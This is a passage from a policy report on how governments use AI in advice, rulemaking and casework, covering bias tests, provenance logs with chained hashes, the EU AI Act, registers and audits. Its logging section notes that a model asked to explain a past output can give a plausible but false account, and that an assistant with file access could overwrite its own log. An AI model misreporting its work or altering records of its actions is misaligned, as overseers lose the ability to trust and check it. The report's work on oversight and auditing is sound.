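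The researchers had asked about the strength of the argument, which was identical, so a reasonable doubt about whether an out-of-character quotation was genuine should not have changed the model's answer. Many people would find an argument for nuclear power more convincing, not less, from an organisation that usually opposes it. An official who did not expect the model's reaction would have no reason to check for it.

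Marsh describes the tests as small and preliminary. They do not measure how often changing a name or source alters an answer, and some similar changes made no difference. In other cases, the model's answer noted that the prompt was worded to get support for a particular assumption. The researchers also used language models to assess some of the answers. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.58 could be chance. The tests show that context can change a model's account of the evidence, but not that this has happened to a real minister.

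### When officials seem to agree

A minister may trust a recommendation more if several officials reach it separately. Suppose she asks five officials which of two policies the evidence supports, and each has a 30 percent chance of choosing the wrong one. If they work independently, the chance that all five choose wrongly is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, so she would be right to find five matching answers reassuring.

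Now suppose all five paste the same template into the same assistant, get the same answer, and pass it on. If the assistant has a 30 percent chance of favouring the worse policy, there is a 30 percent chance that all five recommend it. The minister sees five matching recommendations either way, but when they all come from the same assistant, they contain about as much information as one.

Real offices would fall between these extremes, because officials add their own knowledge and models vary their answers. Officials who studied the same textbooks can also share a mistake without any software. But an assistant can spread one framing across departments that have no contact with each other, and small differences in wording between memos make the advice look more independent than it is. Marsh warns of this effect, citing academic research, but does not document a case of it in government.

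Someone reviewing a single memo cannot detect the problem. An overseer would need to compare advice from many officials and find out which used the same assistant and similar prompts. The minister could reduce the risk herself by asking one official to work without the assistant.

### How US agencies use AI to make rules

US federal agencies make regulations in public, which should make it easier to see how AI affects those regulations. An agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, with the text of the rule and a preamble explaining why the agency wants it. Anyone can then comment, usually through regulations.gov. The agency must answer significant comments before it publishes the final rule, which has its own explanation. To repeal a rule, officials generally have to write a new one, and the process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence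 could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025). People affected by a rule can challenge it in court.

Agencies have used or planned to use AI at every stage. In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained a presentation about DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to The Lowdown Blog (2025), DOGE wanted the tool to check about 200,000 regulations for ones the law no longer required, and expected to find about 100,000 to cut. The housing department, HUD, tried it first. Lambert, in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, quotes an employee there who told the Post that the tool had misread some legal language as going beyond the law when it did not. The Treasury has also reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

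The Transportation Department wants AI to write new rules. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees attended a demonstration of its version of Google Gemini, according to ProPublica. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He typed keywords for a topic that someone in the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

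Sorting comments is a more established use. *DOCKET* (2026) records that the Office of Head Start, which runs a programme for young children in low-income families, published code in 2024 that uses language models to analyse comments on a proposed rule. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal, and the Transportation Department has AI agents that categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the plan, says that *SweetREX*, another deregulation tool, could choose rules to eliminate, draft the proposals, analyse the comments and draft the final rules.

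### The argument for speed

Writing a complex regulation can take years. Gregory Zerzan, the Transportation Department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed.

Faster drafting can benefit the public, because a delayed safety rule leaves people exposed to danger for longer and an outdated rule costs businesses money until someone repeals it. Senator Jon Husted estimates that an AI tool used to streamline Ohio's state code will save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over a decade, although he led that project. Agencies also have fewer people to do the work. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including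 more than 100 lawyers.

The case for using AI is especially strong for handling public comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands on one proposal. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could group comments by the issues they raise and record how the agency dealt with each. That could give the public a clearer account than most agencies provide now.

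But the time saved depends partly on how carefully staff check the results. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that agencies avoid AI where checking its answer would take as much work as producing it. A lawyer can easily check a claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check that it is consistent with all of them. Summaries of public comments are also hard to check, because finding a missing objection may mean reading all the comments. Ascher suggests testing a tool on past rulemakings, where staff have already read the comments, or checking its summary against a sample of comments that staff consider important.

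An agency could also use the tool to exclude some people's comments. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell it to ignore every comment that mentions race, much as DOGE had used ChatGPT to look for DEI in humanities grants. A commenter would see that the final rule did not answer her point, but she could not tell whether anyone had read her comment.

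Even then, her comment might have made no difference. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that in one analysis of 854 federal rules, about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. An ignored comment can still matter in court, because a judge can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant objection.

### The legal risks

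Former officials have warned that AI could make rules easier to overturn. Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, points out that agencies have a legal duty to make reasoned decisions. "When it comes to reasoning, we can't outsource it," she said at a 2025 conference. She thinks having a human in the loop is not enough protection for some of this work. Dan Berkovitz, a former member of the commission that regulates futures trading, expected opponents of a rule to ask who had influenced the model used to draft it, and whether an industry had paid for it.

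Agencies must also defend any model that informs a rule, respond to comments and keep an open mind until they have done so, according to Tech Policy Press. If a tool wrote the replies to objections before anyone had considered them, it would be doubtful that the agency had kept an open mind. Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the AFL-CIO union federation, added that a court might struggle to review a decision if nobody can explain how the AI reached its conclusions.

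This "black box" argument has limits. A court mainly reviews the reasons an agency gives, and nobody can fully inspect a human drafter's thinking either. If officials check an AI-drafted explanation, find it sound and adopt it, a judge may have no reason to reject it. A court is more likely to strike down the rule if the explanation contains mistakes, ignores contrary evidence or fails to answer important comments, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

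People who object to the use of AI itself first have to discover it. Dooling writes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. A challenger with no sign of AI use will also find it hard to argue, under the whole-record rule, that prompts are missing from the record.

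Members of the public can use the comment period to ask whether an agency used AI to draft a proposed rule. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes how his organisation, Governing for Impact, sent 11 questions to the federal government's personnel office about a proposed rule on civil servants. It asked whether the office had used AI and requested the prompts, the outputs and an account of how staff had checked and used them. Courts have long required agencies to disclose important facts and explain the assumptions of computer models. Ascher acknowledges that these requirements may not cover every use of a chatbot, but he thinks an agency would probably have to give a reasoned reply to the legal arguments for disclosure.

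### Estimating how much official text AI wrote

Researchers can look for AI-written text without an agency's cooperation by analysing large collections of documents. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in several collections a language model had written or substantially changed. The method relies on small differences in how often people and models use particular words.

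A simplified example uses a single word. Suppose it appears in 1 percent of sentences that people write and 5 percent of sentences that a model writes. In a new collection, it appears in 1.6 percent of sentences. If a is the share of sentences written by the model, then:

1.6 = 1 × (1 − a) + 5 × a

The solution is a = 0.15, so the model wrote about 15 percent of the sentences. Real estimates combine many words, and researchers run the method on text from before ChatGPT to see how much of that text the method wrongly attributes to AI.

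Liang and colleagues applied the method to 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. The estimated AI share rose from 3.1 percent in early 2023 to 10.1 percent that summer and 13.7 percent by the third quarter of 2024. In 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, the share rose from 1.5 percent, the method's false positive rate, to 17.7 percent. Growth slowed after 2023 in every type of document they studied. Either fewer new people were starting to use AI or AI text was becoming harder to detect, and the method's estimates can't show which.

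These collections consist of publicity and complaints, so they reveal little about policy. Two later studies are more relevant. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a fast-growing share of AI-written text in Swedish and English parliamentary motions, none of which disclosed it. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) applied similar techniques to government documents from two political systems. It notes that AI detectors can fail when someone paraphrases or translates a text, or when the documents differ from those used to develop the detector.

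An estimate for a whole collection does not identify the AI-written documents in it. In the example, the model wrote 1,500 of the 10,000 sentences and used the word in 75 of them, while people wrote the other 8,500 and used it in 85. A sentence containing the word is therefore slightly more likely to come from a person. The errors largely cancel out across thousands of sentences, so the overall estimate can be good even though a judgement about any one sentence is poor.

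A long document contains more evidence of AI use than a single sentence. The parliamentary study classified whole texts as well as paragraphs, and its false positive rate for whole texts was close to zero. If a whole document were flagged, that could justify asking an agency for its drafts, but it would show only that AI had produced much of the wording.

### AI wording and AI influence

The wording of a document can be a poor guide to how AI affected the policy in it, as four invented cases show.

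| What the official did | AI wording in the final document | AI influence on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to repeal a rule, then had an assistant write the explanation | A lot | Probably none |
| Asked an assistant to correct the grammar | Some | None |
| Asked an assistant which rule to repeal, then wrote the explanation herself | None | Possibly decisive |
| Typed in a topic and adopted the draft rule that came back | A lot | Probably large |

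A detector would probably flag the first and last cases and miss the third. An AlgorithmWatch note on how Loi and Marsh used AI for its study illustrates the same problem on a small scale, because a reader could not have learned from the study's prose how each of them used it. Loi used generative AI for research, developing arguments and writing, while Marsh used it only at the end, to look for problems and omissions.

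*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends that policymakers disclose more as AI's role moves from improving a document's language to contributing to its substance. Such disclosure is more useful than a label saying only that someone used AI, which would treat all four cases alike. It still relies on officials to describe their own use accurately, and they may not know how much an early conversation with a chatbot shaped their later views.

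Drafting with a chatbot can also change a regulation's substance without the official noticing. If she leaves a deadline, definition or exemption open, the model will fill it in. For example, if she asks for a rule requiring drone owners to register, the draft might exempt drones under 250 grams. She may accept the exemption because it looks normal, without ever having decided that lighter drones were safe. An investigator could check the prompt to see whether she asked for the exemption, and compare drafts to see whether anyone reconsidered it before the rule took effect.

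## What a log must record, and what the law requires

An investigator needs the original prompt and the drafts to find out whether an official asked a chatbot for an exemption in a rule or the chatbot added it unasked. In the cases so far, this material survived by chance or not at all. Fox happened to keep the spreadsheet with his question to ChatGPT, but nobody has published the Copilot search behind the invented football match. A provenance log would routinely keep such material, including what went into an AI output, which model and prompt produced it, and how people edited and used it.

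### The fields of a provenance log

The log starts with the source documents. It must record each document's version as well as its title, because people add letters to files and replace bad scans.

Many assistants split a file into short passages, score each passage for its similarity to the request, and give the model only the highest-scoring ones. Engineers call this step retrieval. The log should list both the passages that reached the model and those that did not.

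The model also receives two sets of instructions. The vendor or the agency writes the system prompt, which applies to every request and usually isn't visible to officials. The user prompt is the request, which an official types or takes from a template. Either can cause an error, and different people are responsible for each.

The log must record the exact version of the model, because a vendor can replace the model behind a product name such as "Copilot". It must also record settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.

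The log must contain the assistant's complete, unedited output. Hopkins argues that recording that AI was used is not enough if nobody can later tell the machine's wording from the reviewer's. He also wants staff to log serious corrections as "AI near misses", so that an agency can see how often its staff are repairing a tool's work.

The table shows a possible entry for the refused disability claim in the first section, assuming that the assistant used retrieval.

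| Field | Sample entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Claim 4821, one-page summary, 9 March 2026, 10:42 | Whether anyone used the assistant |
| Source documents | 31 documents, 140 pages, including the consultant's letter, version 1 | Whether the evidence was in the file at the time |
| Passages retrieved | Ten, including the sentence about 200 metres on a good day | What the model had to work with |
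| Passages left out | 212, including the sentence about 20 metres on other days (ranked 14th, over the limit of ten) | Whether the omission happened before the model wrote anything |
| System prompt | Agency instructions, version 3 | Whether standing instructions skewed the summary |
| User prompt | Template 17, version 4: "the greatest distance the claimant can walk" | Who asked for that distance |
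| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 0 | Whether a later test uses the same model |
| Output | Full text, including "Consultant confirms claimant can walk 200 metres" | Where the wording of the refusal came from |
| Human edits | Official copied the line into his note and changed two words, 10:51 | How much he reworked it |
| Decision | Refusal, 11:05, with a link to the letter | Who lost what |
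| Deletion date | 9 March 2032 | How long the evidence will last |

An appeal judge could use this entry to trace the mistake in minutes. The search dropped the sentence about the bad days, and the model dropped the words "on a good day" from the sentence it received. Both errors are consistent with a template that asked for the greatest distance. The template's version number matters most to other claimants, because the agency can use it to find every logged refusal made with the same version.

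### How chained hashes reveal changes

A log is weak evidence if the agency can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. Hashes make such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different code. In a chained log, the software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code together:

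code of entry n = hash(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

In a toy version, each new code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the new entry and dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the entries 50, 200 and 75 produce the codes 50, 59 and 58. If someone later changes the 200 to 20, the codes become 50, 73 and 3. Anyone who wrote down the original final code, 58, will know that something has changed.

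The toy function makes it easy to find a second text with the same code, because many numbers leave the same remainder. Doing so is practically impossible with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

Someone who controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate every later code. The agency should therefore send the latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor, perhaps once a day. The code reveals nothing about the claimants, but it exposes any later change to the entries before it. It can't show whether an entry was accurate when it was made, or whether an output was never recorded.

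Separate software, not the assistant, should write the log by copying the prompts, passages and output as they pass between the official and the model. A model's description of its own work is another AI output and can contain the same kinds of error. Some assistants can also edit files, so one with access to the log could overwrite an entry. The assistant, the official and the vendor should have no permission to alter the log.

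### What a log cannot show

In the sample entry, 23 minutes passed between the summary and the refusal. If the agency's case system shows that the official never opened the consultant's letter, he almost certainly relied on the summary. If he opened it, no log can show whether he read the second sentence or believed it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and model versions miss many serious failures, which come from breakdowns in how people divide work with an AI system, oversee it and repair its mistakes. The paper proposes logging those interactions too. Such a record might show that the official questioned the summary or asked for its source. But it would record only behaviour, and an official who knows that the log counts opened documents can open every letter without reading any.

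A log also covers only the tools connected to it. The Copilot search at West Midlands Police was unauthorised, and council staff in the United Kingdom have secretly pasted case notes into ChatGPT. An agency with a perfect log of its own assistant could report in good faith that nobody had used AI on a file, even if an official had summarised it with an AI tool on his phone.

The log also lacks the decision the official would have made without the summary, because he never made it. An investigator can only use the log to estimate that decision, for example by correcting the template and running the request again.

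### Why rerunning a prompt may fail

The vendor may have updated or withdrawn the model since the decision. The agency may have changed the search settings. Many models also choose words partly by chance. Even at a temperature of 0, small differences in how the vendor's computers process a request can change the answer.

Suppose the original model produced the misleading line in 30 percent of runs. A single rerun would then omit the line 70 percent of the time, so one rerun without it proves very little. The probability of ten such reruns in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Even then, the line might be missing because the vendor had improved the model since the refusal.

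An agency can reduce this problem by making the vendor keep old versions of the model available as long as people can challenge the decisions, or by using a model it can keep its own copy of. It still has to keep the original output, because rerunning the model cannot show what the official saw.

Asking the assistant to explain itself is even less reliable. If an investigator asks why the summary left out the bad days, the model might reply that it considered them less relevant. The log shows that this is false, because the sentence about them never reached the model. A model has no stored memory of how it produced an earlier output, so its explanation is a plausible answer to a new question. Some models write out reasoning steps before answering. A log should keep these because they were produced at the time, though they may omit what determined the answer.

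### A proposal to govern prompts in public

Template 17 did so much damage partly because nobody outside the agency could read it. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a shared repository of the prompt templates that public bodies use. Each template would have a version number, a stated purpose, an author group and a history of changes. In the strictest of three arrangements, chosen community organisations could block a template until a time-limited review settled their objection. A disability charity that could read Template 17 would probably have questioned the phrase "the greatest distance" before anyone lost a benefit because of it.

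Mushkani tried the idea with 443 prompts from residents and community groups in a large North American city, which paraphrasing and other additions expanded to 3,317. A model then answered 50 short dilemmas about streets and public spaces. Each answer could favour cars, offer a compromise, or favour walking, cycling and public transport. A single author's prompt produced 12 compromises, while prompts from the repository produced 24 to 26. Twelve raters from six social groups also found the answers more acceptable, and the average score rose from 4.35 to 5.48 out of 7 under the strictest arrangement.

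The test kept the model and the dilemmas the same, so it supports the claim that changing the prompt alone can change an output. It provides little evidence about case files, where a compromise may be wrong. The strictest arrangement also cut the average time to fix a harmful output from about 30 hours to 6, but those figures come from simulated incidents and assumed procedures.

One objection to publishing prompts is that some claimants would game the system by putting the phrases an assistant searches for in their letters. Mushkani suggests publishing each template's history and authorship while restricting the text where necessary, but restricting Template 17's text would have hidden the wording that caused the harm. Well-funded groups might also dominate the repository, and frequent vetoes could make prompts too cautious to be useful.

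### A proposal to audit what the search excluded

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI assistants to the officials in imperial China who decided which papers reached the emperor. The emperor kept the final say, but he could not consider reports the officials withheld. The paper therefore proposes a right to audit "negative provenance", meaning a record of what the system left out.

The record would list separately the passages the model received, those the search found but ranked too low, and those the system cut for length. Each exclusion would have a standard reason, such as redundancy or age. The row for omitted passages in the sample entry follows this idea. A reviewer could then check, across thousands of claims, whether the search regularly drops the same kind of evidence, such as descriptions of bad days.

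Logging what the search excluded does not help when the model receives the whole document. If an asylum tool reads all 50 pages of an interview and its summary omits the arrest of the applicant's brother, the log will correctly show that the search excluded nothing. The model left out the arrest when it wrote the summary, so a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the summary with the transcript.

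Niu also examines whether failures become harder to see as governments digitise. In ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, when a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident there the following year. The evidence is weak, because one of the two estimates is not statistically significant by the usual standard and the other rests on six countries. Niu accepts that more capable administrations may simply have fewer failures. The finding gives some reason to keep records that do not depend on press coverage, but the study did not test whether recording exclusions would uncover more harm.

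### Cost, privacy and candour

Checking log entries costs much more than storing them. If each entry took up 100 kilobytes of text, an agency with 40,000 claims a year would need 4 gigabytes of storage for a year's entries, which fits on a phone. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 40,000 would take about 13,300 hours, or a year's work for eight full-time staff. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take 133 hours.

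Privacy is a harder problem, because a log is one more place from which medical details can leak. The agency can limit the risk by logging references to documents in its case system instead of copying them into the log, and by deleting entries on time. But deleting entries too early destroys evidence that a claimant may need.

Officials may object to a record of every document they open and how long they spend on it. A manager could use it to rank them by speed, which would discourage the careful checking the log is meant to encourage. Staff who distrust the log can also avoid it by using a chatbot on their own phones. An agency could bar managers from using the log for routine performance reviews and open it only for appeals, inspections and suspected misconduct. Misconduct should stay on that list because officials may hide their use of AI, as the government lawyer Renfer at first did from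 the court.

The best argument against publishing every prompt is that officials may stop asking an assistant what is wrong with their plans, just as they may stop asking lawyers if legal advice is published. But an agency can keep a prompt without publishing it. It could publish the templates it applies to thousands of people and keep officials' exploratory questions confidential for some years, while letting a judge or inspector see those questions in a dispute.

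### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

Apart from outright bans, the EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including the uses listed in Annex III. The list covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum and visa applications, and AI that helps judges research facts and law.

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. It does not mention prompts, omitted passages or human edits, so the provider of a summarising tool could argue that logging times, versions and error messages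 is enough.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That minimum would have been too short for the humanities grantees, who learned of ChatGPT's role nine months after losing their money.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person who has suffered a legal or similarly significant harm ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system". The decision must be "on the basis of" the system's output, but a human can make it. The right is therefore broader than the rule on solely automated decisions in the SCHUFA case.

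The quality of the explanation will depend on the log. With the sample entry, the agency could tell the claimant that its template asked for her greatest walking distance and that the search left out the next sentence. If the log listed only times and versions, the agency could say only that an official had used a summarising tool.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

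- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Providers can declare for themselves that their system qualifies, according to the law firm Freshfields.

A vendor could call almost any summary preparatory. The Act's introductory text partly supports this, because its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and "text and speech processing". But a summary also determines what an official reads first, and perhaps everything the official reads.

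The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the guidelines, a component of a larger system cannot use the exemption if the components' combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* notes that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that scores an applicant's credibility would therefore probably lose the exemption, while one that only summarises the applicant's interview might keep it. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

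The table applies the Act's wording to European equivalents of some tools in this report.

| Use of AI | Listed in Annex III? | Exempt under Article 6(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Probably | Probably |
| Listing the pages where an applicant describes torture | Yes | Probably |
| Summarising an interview for the official who decides | Yes | Doubtful if it influences the decision |
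| Scoring requests for benefits by risk of fraud | Probably | No, because it profiles claimants |
| Researching the law for a judge | Yes | Doubtful |
| Summarising legal advice for a minister | No | Does not need the exemption |
| Drafting a regulation | No | Does not need the exemption |
| Choosing humanities grants to cancel | Probably not | Does not need the exemption |

The last three uses can affect thousands of people, but Article 12 would not require a log of any of them.

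General-purpose chatbots complicate the classification, which depends on a system's intended purpose. A company that sells an office chatbot does not usually intend it for asylum decisions. Under Article 25, an agency that gives the chatbot that purpose can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The law is less clear when one official does so without permission.

### Application dates after the Digital Omnibus

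Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was available by October.

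| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 6(3), 12, 19 and 26, for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties, for public authorities' systems already in service by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

A ministry that introduces a summarising tool in November 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

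*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date the right to an explanation takes effect, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. Anyone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

The Omnibus also weakened a check on the exemption. Providers that rely on Article 6(3) must still register their systems in an EU database, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons. The public will see which of the four conditions a provider claims to meet, but not why. Regulators can request the full assessment, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through regulators where their work requires it. Entries for asylum, migration and law enforcement systems go into a part of the database that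 the public cannot see.

### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board in 2019, leaves less room for argument about preparatory tasks because it covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. Having an official sign the decision does not by itself exempt a department. The government's guide to generative AI gives the example of summarising a client's data, which it says can affect how an officer views the case.

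A federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses such a system. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. The directive also requires departments to tell people about the system, explain its decisions and keep records of them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

The directive has gaps too. It is a government policy, not a statute, so the consequences of a breach are mainly administrative. It covers decisions about clients but not advice to ministers. It applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and Chinook, the immigration spreadsheet tool whose working notes the department deleted, dates from 2018. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the directive depends on their own account of what a tool does, much as the EU exemption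 depends on the provider's.

### Prompts as public records

Where no AI law applies, older rules on public records may still require an agency to keep a prompt. American federal law defines records broadly enough to include one. The regulations on drafts and rough notes require agencies to keep them if other staff received them for official purposes and they contain unique information that helps explain a decision. A prompt template that a whole office uses would probably qualify, but a question that one official typed and showed to nobody might not, even if the official relied on the answer to decide a claim.

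Freedom of information laws generally give people access to what a public body already holds, so they don't cover prompts that someone has lawfully deleted. New Scientist obtained Peter Kyle's seven questions to ChatGPT because they still existed when it asked.

The New Zealand Government's *Transparency and GenAI* describes a model official preparing a report for her manager. She enters her use of AI in a public register, notes what data she put in and what she used the output for, and marks the passages that AI generated. The guidance "strongly" recommends that every agency publish such a register.

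Current practice falls short of this. In 2026 someone requested a list of the AI tools in use across the public service and details of AI use in advice to ministers. According to the Public Service Commission's reply of 29 July, *Official Information Request* (2026), the government's central digital agency held no such list and no impact or privacy assessments for the tools. Its surveys had not identified how agencies used AI in advice to ministers. The agency also did not routinely tell its own minister when it used AI, because "the expectation is that it is used widely across our work". But a minister who assumes that AI contributed to everything still doesn't know whether it corrected the spelling in a briefing or chose the options.

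### What registers of AI tools leave out

Public registers let people find out that a tool exists, which is the first thing an affected person needs to know. In *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026) collected 27 initiatives that document government AI or promote its oversight, including official registers in Canada, Barcelona and the Basque Country. They found that many such initiatives focus on North America and Europe. The authorities that supervise data protection and access to information often lack the mandate or resources to check how governments use AI. Some of the initiatives do not depend on governments to disclose their own tools. In France, for example, an independent group runs an observatory of public algorithms.

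The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish entries for tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that deal directly with the public. A department can leave out a drafting assistant if it considers its influence minor. Even tools that seem to qualify can be missing, like the Home Office's asylum tools, or only partly described, like the benefits department's fraud model.

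A register entry also describes a tool in general, whereas a claimant needs to know what happened to her own file. If she learned from the register that the agency uses a summarising assistant, she could ask for the log of her case, but the agency could provide it only if it had kept one.

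## Audits and experiments that measure what AI changes

A log cannot record what officials would have decided without an AI assistant, but overseers can estimate it by comparing many cases if someone has collected the right data. Most audits instead collect evidence of whether an agency follows its own rules.

### What Ontario's auditor could see

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario, who audits the Canadian province's government for its legislature, reported on AI use in a public service of about 55,000 people. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is mainly a compliance audit, which compares the government's controls with the government's own AI directive and with practice elsewhere.

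The government had approved only one generative AI website, a protected version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Between April and August 2025, unapproved sites accounted for 94 percent of staff use of popular generative AI sites. About 12,000 staff visited roughly 400 AI-related sites. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of these a score of five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe. By August only 1,800 staff, or 3 percent, had completed the government's optional course on responsible use.

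The ministry in charge could see which sites staff visited and how much they sent, but it had no controls to monitor what they uploaded. Its records would look almost the same whether an official asked ChatGPT to shorten a speech or pasted in a claimant's medical history of the same length.

The auditors also reviewed tests of AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation between a doctor and a patient into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had given every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 tools the agency approved had made mistakes.

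| Problem in the notes | Approved tools, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

These tools could pass because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached 407 points, above the pass mark of 371. Two recordings are too few to give a reliable error rate. Vendors also produced the notes without supervision, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

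The audit contains little information about what happened to the public. The auditors interviewed officials and examined policies, projects, procurement files and usage statistics, but they do not list any review of decisions about individuals. The clearest harm they describe is a privacy breach at a hospital in September 2024. An unapproved transcription tool, used by a former staff member, recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

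An auditor with the same access could also draw a random sample of case files from officials who used the unapproved sites and check the decisions for errors. A higher error rate than in other officials' files would justify a closer look, but it would not prove that AI caused the errors, because officials who turn to a chatbot may be busier or less experienced than their colleagues.

The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight.

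### The same care record with the gender changed

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports a paired test on real records from a London council. The test used 617 short descriptions that social workers had written about the needs of older people, whose average age was 82.5.

Rickman had a language model rewrite each description with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else changed. A program then discarded any pair whose sentences differed in length. Rickman also removed records of domestic violence and records that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch's prompts about AI regulation varied the politicians' opinions as well as their names.

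Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Rickman compared the summaries' emotional tone and how often they mentioned themes such as physical health and used particular words.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. The older models showed some, and Gemma showed the most.

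| Term in Gemma's summaries | Uses in the male versions | Uses in the female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "Text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

The last row reflects how Gemma's summaries often began, with a description of the document for a woman ("The text describes...") and a description of the person for a man. Gemma described one man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". From the same record with the gender changed, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman's summary referred to these as "health complications".

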